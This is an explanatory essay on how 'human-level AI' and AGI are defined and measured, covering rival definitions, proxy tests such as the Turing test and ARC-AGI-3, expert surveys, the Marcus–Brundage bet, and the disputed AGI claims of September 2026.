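# Capability milestones for human-level AI, and whether AI abilities will match the human pattern

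## What "human-level" can mean

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that does as well as people. Forecasters try to predict when it will arrive, and several companies have made it their goal, often under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI with broad ability comparable to a person's. People use both terms for quite different claims, even though each sounds like a single level of ability. "As well as people" is incomplete until someone specifies which people, at which tasks and under what conditions.

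The term AGI dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud, writing about nanotechnology and international security, described AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could be used in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, quotes him in its briefing *AGI*. Shane Legg coined the term independently in 2001. The researchers who adopted it wanted to distinguish their goal from narrow AI, which does one thing well. One of their examples was Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) points out that Deep Blue could not apply its skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming.

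A *milestone* is a specific, checkable achievement that people take as a sign of how far AI has come, such as beating a chess champion or writing a paper that a scientific journal accepts. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Most of the systems in question rely on *large language models* (LLMs), programs that learn to predict the next word of a text and pick up many other abilities in the process. An *agent* is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code runner and a browser. Its *scaffold*, or harness, is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions.

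The scaffold complicates any comparison with people, since the same model can do much better inside a better scaffold. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, likens crediting the model with that improvement to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. It still recommends testing the whole system, because developers often keep its inner workings private and the parts may be inseparable.

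### Which people, which tasks, on what terms

"Human-level" can mean the level of the median adult, a well-educated adult, the median member of a profession or the best expert alive, and a machine may pass one of these standards years before it passes the next. A machine that answers legal questions better than half of all adults, for example, may still be little help to someone who needs a lawyer, because most adults know little law. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States), because real situations call for knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through schooling. They would report the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system above the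 median on all ten would match at least half the sample on every faculty, and a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample.

The range of tasks expected of human-level AI has narrowed over the decades. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare, tell a joke and grease a car. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. A definition can also require "most" tasks or "all" of them. *Human-Level AI* (2014), by AI Impacts, a research group known for its surveys of AI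 researchers, uses waiters as an example. If a few diners insist on a human waiter, machines cannot fully compete for the job, but this would hardly matter. "All" therefore seems too strict. But "most" needs a measure, and counting tasks, working hours or wages could each give a different answer.

Whether an AI counts as human-level can also depend on its cost, speed and reliability. AI Impacts asks whether an AI that does everything a person does, but costs ten billion dollars a year, is human-level. It is for someone worried about what such a machine might do, but not for an employer, so AI Impacts separates "human-level at any cost" from "human-level at human cost". A low price can also make up for lower quality. If machines gave everyone slightly worse haircuts for almost nothing, hairdressers might vanish. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately, since a system that fixes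 a software bug in one minute is worth more than one that takes six hours. They also warn that the same system can give wildly different results when it repeats a long task. Saying that a system can do a task may therefore mean that it succeeds nine times in ten, or only once in a hundred tries, with a person picking out the good result.

### The main definitions

In its surveys, AI Impacts defines *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think of "feasibility, not adoption", so a job counts once a machine could do it, even if no employer uses one.

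OpenAI's 2018 charter uses the definition "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is looser than HLMI because it replaces "every" with "most" and sets no condition on cost. It also leaves out everything people do without pay. METR's own definition requires an AI to automate nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would do it, even complicated projects that take several months. METR also lists some definitions based on economic effects, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. Those depend on markets and customers as much as on what the AI can do.

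Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, another DeepMind proposal, start from the common use of AGI for a system "at least as capable as a human at most tasks" and replace the single threshold with a grid. One side of the grid is generality, narrow or general. The other is performance, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the rungs in its summary:

- No AI
- Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better
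- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults
- Superhuman: better than every human

The grid separates performance from generality, which everyday talk of AGI runs together. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) gives the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT an "Emerging" general system in 2023. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives systems from about 2024 the same rating, and lists AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as a narrow "Virtuoso".

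The scale compares systems with an unskilled human at the bottom, skilled adults in the middle, and everybody at the top. Its percentiles are less exact than they look. Scientific American noted that the proposal does not specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, or how to establish the human skill levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object instead to treating generality as a yes-or-no property, and propose five degrees of it.

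In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and early leader in AI, proposed an "employment test" for human-level AI. It is the oldest of the well-known tests based on work, and the one that requires the most physical ability. To pass, "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces his sample of jobs from an American listing, which includes paralegal, geographer and computer programmer as well as dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and marriage counselor. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs. He answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things."

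Nilsson also kept to the wide scope in *The Future of Work*, where he wrote that strong AI aims at all the tasks people can perform, "cognitive as well as physical". His test has a gap, however, which his 2005 article partly acknowledges. The article claims that human-level AI would imply the automation of most paid tasks. But automating those tasks would not imply human-level AI, because a thousand special-purpose machines might do a thousand jobs without any of them having general ability. Nilsson did not want that outcome, and Adams and colleagues quote him arguing for general-purpose systems that can learn any of these jobs, as a person can.

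| Definition | Compared with | Tasks | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Human workers, task by task | Every task, physical ones included | Unaided, better and cheaper; feasible, whether or not in use |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans", with no further detail | Most economically valuable work | Highly autonomous; no condition on cost |
| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" rung | Median skilled adult | A wide range of non-physical tasks, learning new skills included | Potential rather than deployment |
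| Employment test | People who hold the jobs | Paid jobs, physical ones included | Acceptable performance |
| METR | Experts | Vast majority of non-physical work | Automates the work, months-long projects included |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with upper secondary education | Ten mental faculties | Same instructions and tools as people; speed as a separate measure |

These differences can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by researchers, found that differing definitions account for much of the apparent disagreement about AGI. In one large survey, the median date for HLMI came 69 years before the median date for "full automation of labor". The report also found that substantial disagreement remains among people who share a definition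 and look at the same data.

AI Impacts points out that if "human-level" means matching people at every task, the first human-level machine would in practice be superhuman at many of them. Machines improve at different skills at different rates, so by the time the last skill reaches the human level, many others will have gone far past it. Another definition requires only that a machine be competitive with a person overall, strong in some places and weak in others. AI Impacts finds this hard to define precisely. For example, a company may pay more for a microscope than for a worker, but that doesn't make the microscope human-level.

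### A worked example: writing a scientific paper

The median adult has never written a scientific paper, so an AI that writes a single dull but passable one already outperforms the median adult at this task, as does a weak graduate student.

A machine's percentile rank at writing scientific papers depends heavily on the reference group. Let *p* be the share of adults who have published a paper, and *q* the share of published scientists whose papers are worse than the machine's. If every unpublished adult counts as unable to write one, the machine outranks a share (1 − *p*) + *pq* of all adults. Suppose, hypothetically, that one adult in 200 has published (*p* = 0.005) and that the machine beats only a tenth of those who have (*q* = 0.1). It then outranks 99.55% of adults, which puts it above the 99th percentile, the "Virtuoso" mark on the DeepMind scale, but it is only at the 10th percentile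 of published scientists, well short of "Competent". Morris and colleagues avoid the inflated figure by ranking their middle levels among *skilled* adults, but then someone has to decide whether that group includes a first-year doctoral student or a surgeon who once put her name to a case report.

A claim of human-level ability in science becomes interesting when the comparison is with the median published scientist, because people near that level do most science. Matching the best scientists is a different kind of achievement, because they open questions that others then work on for years. A machine could surpass the median scientist at every ordinary paper without ever opening such a question. Top performance is also hard to measure. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile of their sample to its maximum because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

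"Write" is also ambiguous. It may mean turning a scientist's results into prose, or it may mean choosing the question, running the experiments, analysing the data and then writing the paper. All of that happens on a computer in parts of computer science, but much of biology requires somebody to handle samples, so a definition that excludes physical work leaves out a good part of the job. The success rate and the amount of human help matter too. A machine that produces one acceptable paper after a researcher has thrown away fifty drafts has done something different from one that succeeds most of the time unattended. A checkable claim would be, for example, that an agent given only a topic in machine learning produces papers that reviewers rate above the median submission to a named conference, in at least half of its attempts and for less than a researcher's wages.

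### Has AI already reached the human level?

Musser reports that OpenAI's release of a new model in September 2026 renewed the argument about whether AGI had arrived. *Nature* had already published the case that it had in February, in a Comment entitled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at the University of California San Diego whose fields range from philosophy to computer science. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, explained their reasoning.

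Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as breadth, meaning ability across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They think it does not require perfection, since human experts make mistakes, or universality, since no individual can do every cognitive task. They also think it does not require a body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost wholly through text and synthesised speech and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They treat speed, efficiency and profit as possible products of intelligence rather than part of its definition. They sort the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers. The lowest is conversation good enough for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a text exchange. In a March 2025 study at the same university, judges took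 OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier covers gold-medal results at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier covers revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that leading models meet the two lower tiers, and that few humans meet the highest. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too", Chen told Johnson.

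The argument depends largely on the true premise that no single person has every human ability. HLMI compares the machine with the whole workforce, including surgeons at surgery and translators at translation, a standard no human has ever met. Chen and colleagues compare the machine with one individual instead, so they can say "yes" without contradicting a forecaster who thinks HLMI is decades off.

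Still, the premise does not make every gap harmless. People have different specialities but share many basic abilities. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a significant weakness in even one of their ten faculties would fail at some real-world tasks that most people manage. The premise alone cannot settle whether the things a model cannot do resemble a layman's ignorance of surgery or a deficit that would be conspicuous in almost anybody.

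Several replies followed. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their response in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI. They argue that the term originally meant robust and flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including new ones, and that later writers diluted it into benchmark scores or economic output. This simplifies the history somewhat, since Gubrud's 1997 definition was already based partly on usefulness in industrial and military operations. They are more convincing when they question the evidence, noting that benchmarks isolate narrow skills, that developers train models on material resembling the tests, and that chatbots passed for human years ago by exploiting the gullibility of their judges.

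They also cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident verdicts. A test that scored confidence as well as accuracy would detect this difference in behaviour. Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but such figures depend on how firms adopt the technology, and the Comment was about ability. They add that current models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and need people to set and check their work. Unlike the complaint about definitions, these claims are about the models of early 2026, and newer models could overturn them.

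Other critics object to judging by behaviour at all. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the Comment's conclusion to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as equally opaque when only people are. Engineers built the models and know that they work by statistically predicting text, which Vannacci thinks explains their output without any appeal to intelligence. He would accept AGI only on evidence that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. Probably no machine could meet that condition, since its mechanism produces everything it does. Bergen, who co-wrote the Comment, also disputes the premise that engineers understand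 the models. He told Johnson that the builders of these systems do not understand why they succeeded.

In the same month, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) argued in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that AI should not be compared with an individual human, because human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. On that view, Chen and colleagues moved the comparison in the wrong direction, and a machine that outperforms any one scientist has yet to be compared with a laboratory or a discipline.

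Morris and colleagues deliberately define the levels on their scale by capabilities, not processes, so the objections from Salvaggio and Vannacci do not affect a system's rating. But the process matters when someone treats success at one task as a sign of ability at another, which is the usual reason for setting a milestone. A person who passes the bar exam can normally do many other things that the exam doesn't cover, and examiners rely on this. Mitchell warns that the inference may fail for a machine with the same score.

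## Tests and task lists proposed as marks of human-level AI

If a machine passing a test is weaker evidence of ability than a person passing it, milestones for AI have to be chosen more carefully. In 2023 the software engineer Steve Newman proposed four requirements for a good milestone, which appear in Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*. A milestone should be clearly defined and easy to evaluate, indicate a real effect on the economy and society, and bear directly on the question of interest rather than on an easier stand-in. It should also have no "degenerate solutions", which are ways of satisfying its wording without the intended achievement.

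Newman's example of a degenerate solution is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a collection of stories and aphorisms by a program called Racter, published in 1984. The book would have met the milestone "an AI publishes a work of fiction" that year. But Newman doubts that it would have found a publisher if a person had written it, and Racter had none of the abilities that authors normally need. Any milestone of the form "an AI does X for the first time" has the same weakness when X is broad, because a fluke or a curiosity will count.

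A *proxy test* is an easily scored task that stands in for a harder ability. Chess was once a proxy for reasoning, and the bar exam is a proxy for practising law. Newman observes that in both cases the proxy was easier for machines than the ability it stood for. Search and rules of thumb for judging positions were enough for excellent chess. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the bar exam although it lacked long-term memory, could not reason reliably at length and sometimes made up facts. Newman attributes the pass to memorising a huge library of training material.

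This keeps happening because the features that lead people to pick a proxy also help a machine. The domain is closed, the booklet contains everything the candidate needs, and anyone can mark the answers. A program can search a closed domain, a model can absorb decades of past papers, and developers can train against a test thousands of times if software can score it. Exam results indicate legal skill in people because both come from years of study and an ability to follow arguments, but a machine's score may have another cause. Newman's contrasting case is the driverless car, which has to work outside a closed domain and whose progress had consistently fallen short of expectations when he wrote.

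Tests can overstate or understate ability. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious cues. It adds that a test taker may look stupid only because the procedure is unfamiliar.

### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 as a clearer substitute for the question "Can machines think?" Claims that a program had passed it go back to the 1960s.

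Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran the stricter version of the Turing test, which produced the 73% figure now cited by people who say AGI has arrived. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), each judge held two five-minute text conversations at the same time, one with a person and one with a program, and then had to say which was the person. The judges were undergraduates in one experiment and paid online participants in the other. If judges couldn't tell a program from a person, they would pick the program half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual human. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from half.

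Both models had instructions to play a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without this persona, the same GPT-4.5 model won only 36% of the time. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions. It won 23% of the time, while GPT-4o, which could write software and pass exams, won 21%. No plausible measure of intelligence would rate those two as equal, so the judges were mostly responding to conversational style.

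The Turing test is a poor proxy for general ability, but it is a good direct test of whether a machine can pass as a person in a five-minute conversation with a stranger. That narrower ability matters a good deal to anyone worried about fraud.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC tests are an attempt to avoid the failures of earlier proxies. François Chollet, an AI researcher, devised the first in 2019. It is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver deduces a hidden rule and applies it to a new grid. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, told Scientific American in *Tests that AIs Often Fail and Humans Ace Could Pave the Way* that the foundation defines intelligence as the ability to learn new things. Each puzzle has a new rule, so the tests should measure something that memorised knowledge cannot supply.

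The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and found that people can solve all of them. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. On 3 September, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the foundation published two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

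The difference lies in the harness, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compress long conversations. Evaluators can also set how much the model reasons before it acts. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at "low" effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including no extra reasoning. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) with the adapter.

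Astra could probably work out the games all along but kept losing its earlier reasoning in the Standard harness. Human players remember their reasoning between moves, so the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions people played under, and the 62.7% may partly reflect an unfamiliar procedure. ARC Prize still has a reasonable case for the Standard harness, which treats every developer's model alike and leaves the model to decide what is worth remembering, something the foundation thinks a future AGI should manage. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary and closed to rival developers. That does not fit the foundation's account, in which an adapter lets a model use whatever features its own provider has built, and open-source testing code documents both harnesses.

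Astra also learned quickly. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who finished the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in this way even after machines could complete the games. In under six months, its benchmark went from almost entirely unsolved to *saturated*, meaning that the best systems score too high for it to tell them apart.

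The foundation had said at the launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, and it repeated this in September. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most of life lacks. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the benchmark measures one part of general intelligence, the ability to adapt quickly to something new. ARC-AGI-3 measures that part well, much better than the Turing test measures thinking, but it is still a proxy for the rest of general intelligence.

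### Asking researchers about many tasks at once

A long list of tasks is less affected if any one test turns out to be flawed. The best-known list comes from AI Impacts, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it contacted people who had published at six leading venues. According to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 of them answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The list had 39 tasks, from folding laundry to solving a famous problem in mathematics. Respondents estimated when each would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in under a year if it chose to. Each person answered for four tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task.

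The published dates come out of some arithmetic. Every respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. As Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), they fitted a smooth curve *G*ᵢ(*t*) to the answers of each respondent *i*, giving that person's probability that the task is feasible by year *t*. They then averaged the curves:

*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *G*ᵢ(*t*)

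The headline date is the year in which *F* reaches 0.5, which may not be a date that any respondent believes in. If half the respondents were certain of 2035 and the other half of 2135, *F* would stay at 0.5 for the century in between, and the headline date could move by decades if a few of them changed their answers. Real answers were less extreme but still ranged widely.

The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Half the respondents were given a probability and named the year by which a milestone would be that likely, and the other half were given a year and estimated the probability. For HLMI, which covers every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

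Most of the tasks looked close. All but six of the 39 had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, that is by 2033. Those that bear on research fell into two groups:

- Respondents gave an even chance or better by 2028 to an AI fine-tuning a language model by itself (training an existing model further on new data). Replicating a machine-learning paper, winning the Putnam mathematics competition for undergraduates and finding the equations that govern a virtual world all had 50% dates around the mid-2030s or earlier.
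- Producing a machine-learning paper, proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem came much later. Grace and colleagues had to plot them on a separate scale reaching to the middle of the next century. The only other task on that scale was wiring a house.

AI systems have since managed several of these tasks. Current chatbots routinely write simple Python programs and decent high-school history essays. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, although the exam questions were already public.

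The most striking case is the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving one by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) relays OpenAI's account that an internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and notes that the proof had not yet been independently scrutinized. If it holds, AI completed one of the tasks on the list that were expected to take longest in less than three years.

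### "All tasks" by 2047, "all occupations" by 2116

The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. AI Impacts asked a different group of respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their 50% date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that surpass people at every task should also surpass them at every occupation, and full automation of labor should come no later than HLMI. Yet in every edition of the survey up to 2023, its 50% date was more than sixty years later.

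Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. It may be purely an effect of wording, or respondents may see less connection between tasks and jobs than logic suggests. Respondents were also asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the HLMI question. Before the question about all occupations, they estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then thought of a job that would be among the last to go. That last step seems a likely cause, because it makes people think of a hard case just before they answer, whereas "every task" brings no particular example to mind. The data cannot separate these explanations, because the two questions differed in all these ways at once.

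Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT spread, researchers' forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the dates moved only one year closer on average, and for 11 of them the dates moved further away. A task forecast to be five years away has little room to move closer, which explains part of the difference. But researchers' views of particular tasks apparently changed much less than their views of HLMI.

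AI Impacts published the next edition in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The respondents answered in December 2024, before GPT-4.5 and Astra existed. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports the main figures as a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and a 50% chance of the automation of all occupations by 2098. The gap between the two dates had narrowed to 56 years but was no better explained than before. About 10% of those invited replied. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it samples from.

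### A bet on ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a shorter list in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set ten tasks:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
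2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of *New York Times* quality, without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language or from talking with a non-expert.
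7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. The systems may be partly tailored to each task, but ten unrelated programs would not count. Each task should require no more than roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The loser will donate to charity, $2,000 if it is Marcus and $20,000 if it is Brundage. At those stakes, the bet is fair to Brundage only if he puts his chance of winning at about 91% (20,000/22,000). Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's own confidence from the odds.

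The bet is harder for Brundage than "eight of ten" suggests. Ordinary adults might be expected to do the first four tasks, the next two require experts, and the last four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. Even if AI does all of the first six, Brundage still needs two of the last four. Proof-checking looks the most achievable of these, so he would probably also need a prizewinning book, a prizewinning screenplay or a revolutionary discovery. Early in 2025, 54 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

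The bet is still open, and its judges may take months after the deadline to decide. Some of the evidence from September 2026 helps Brundage. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 bear on the fourth task, although success at small grid games falls far short of being able to play almost any video game. OpenAI says that Astra put the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could verify, which is the skill the tenth task tests, but the amended terms require success on 20 papers out of 20 from different areas of mathematics. If the proof survives scrutiny, the judges will also have to decide whether it amounts to a Nobel-calibre discovery, since even a great theorem need not shift a paradigm.

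### Two questions on Metaculus

Marcus and Brundage accepted vague words such as "Oscar-calibre" and appointed judges to interpret them. Metaculus hosts two much-quoted questions on the arrival of AGI that rely instead on criteria anyone could check. For "weakly general AI", a single system must do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition;
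- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd schemas, sentences in which a pronoun is ambiguous to anyone without common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

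The other question, on the first "general AI" system, is more demanding. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. It must also assemble a detailed model car, a Ferrari 312 T4 or equivalent, from instructions. It must average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, with no subject below 75%. Finally, it must solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

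Each question resolves only when a single system has met all four conditions, so the forecast date depends on whichever condition takes longest to meet. That condition may have little to do with general intelligence. For example, a language model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT papers, and few laboratories have a reason to work on an Atari game from 1984. The second definition, with its model car, still requires physical skill, which most definitions of AGI have dropped.

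The bet and the Metaculus questions show that Newman's first and third requirements are hard to meet together. A test that can be scored exactly usually measures a proxy for the ability in question, and measuring the ability directly usually requires someone to judge the result.

### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at Astra's launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", without using any of these lists. He said that in a few years people would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Information Age reported that he stressed Astra's ability to operate a user's computer, often at superhuman speed. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more Nvidia processors,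 according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

Huang had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March, almost six months before Astra's release (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). Both men also have an interest in the claim. Nvidia sells the processors, and Walsh pointed out that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he allowed that it was "sort of" here.

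The AGI Society, which lists a conference and a journal on the subject, noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition or a test. On 10 September it published a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. The society assumes that no test is generally accepted. The tests it considers include Turing's game, psychometric tests, Nilsson's employment test, the ten tasks of the Marcus–Brundage bet, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. They also include the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers cannot explain from its design.

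Much of the comparison depends on who ran each test and on which model. For Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, but for ARC-AGI-3 it had independent results on Astra itself. Most of the other scores came from OpenAI. They included 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs; and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done by typing commands. Brockman's point about computer use looks weaker given the OSWorld score, because superhuman speed is less useful in a system that fails more than a quarter of the tasks. The society also declined to credit Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, because a different model had produced it.

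Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* summarises the society's cautious conclusion that the published evidence is not yet enough to say Astra is AGI. The review separates tests that Astra took from results of earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable evidence. Enthusiasts and sceptics can both overlook the difference between an ability that nobody has tested and one that the model lacks.

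The consultancy Forrester reached the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. Its analysts Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri class Astra as an early form of "competent" AGI because it learns, collaborates and builds tools. They concede that its learning lasts only for a single session, its collaboration is unreliable and it needs close supervision. Few employers would call a person with those limitations competent, so the classification depends heavily on what the analysts mean by "competent".

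### Have the goalposts moved?

Forrester also accuses the sceptics of changing the standard. Within hours of Huang's post, Marcus had called it an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat" and pointed to the ten tasks of his bet. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester objects that Marcus had earlier helped to write a different definition of AGI, and that several of the ten tasks describe something closer to superintelligence.

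The complaint has a long history, and Newman describes the pattern behind it. Someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, and someone else writes a program that passes it. Everyone can see how the program works, so they conclude that the test never required intelligence and start looking for a new one. At least one step in this is bad reasoning, because understanding how a machine does something is no evidence that the achievement was trivial.

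The reply is that the old tests were bad proxies. This is clearly correct for chess, since programs like Deep Blue had none of the general reasoning that people hoped to measure. It was also correct for the bar exam in 2023, because GPT-4 lacked abilities that any practising lawyer needs. But the reply needs new evidence for each new system, and GPT-4's failings in 2023 are not evidence about Astra, which was released in 2026. Someone who dismisses Astra's results should be able to name an ability that the test was supposed to indicate and show that Astra lacks it.

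By that standard, Forrester's complaint against Marcus is half right. Marcus did not invent the ten tasks after Astra appeared, since they date from the 2024 bet and essays of the two years before it. The tasks work as a sufficient condition for AGI, and the bet treats success at eight of them as strong evidence of general intelligence. But failing them does not show that a system lacks it, because nearly every human would fail the last four as well.

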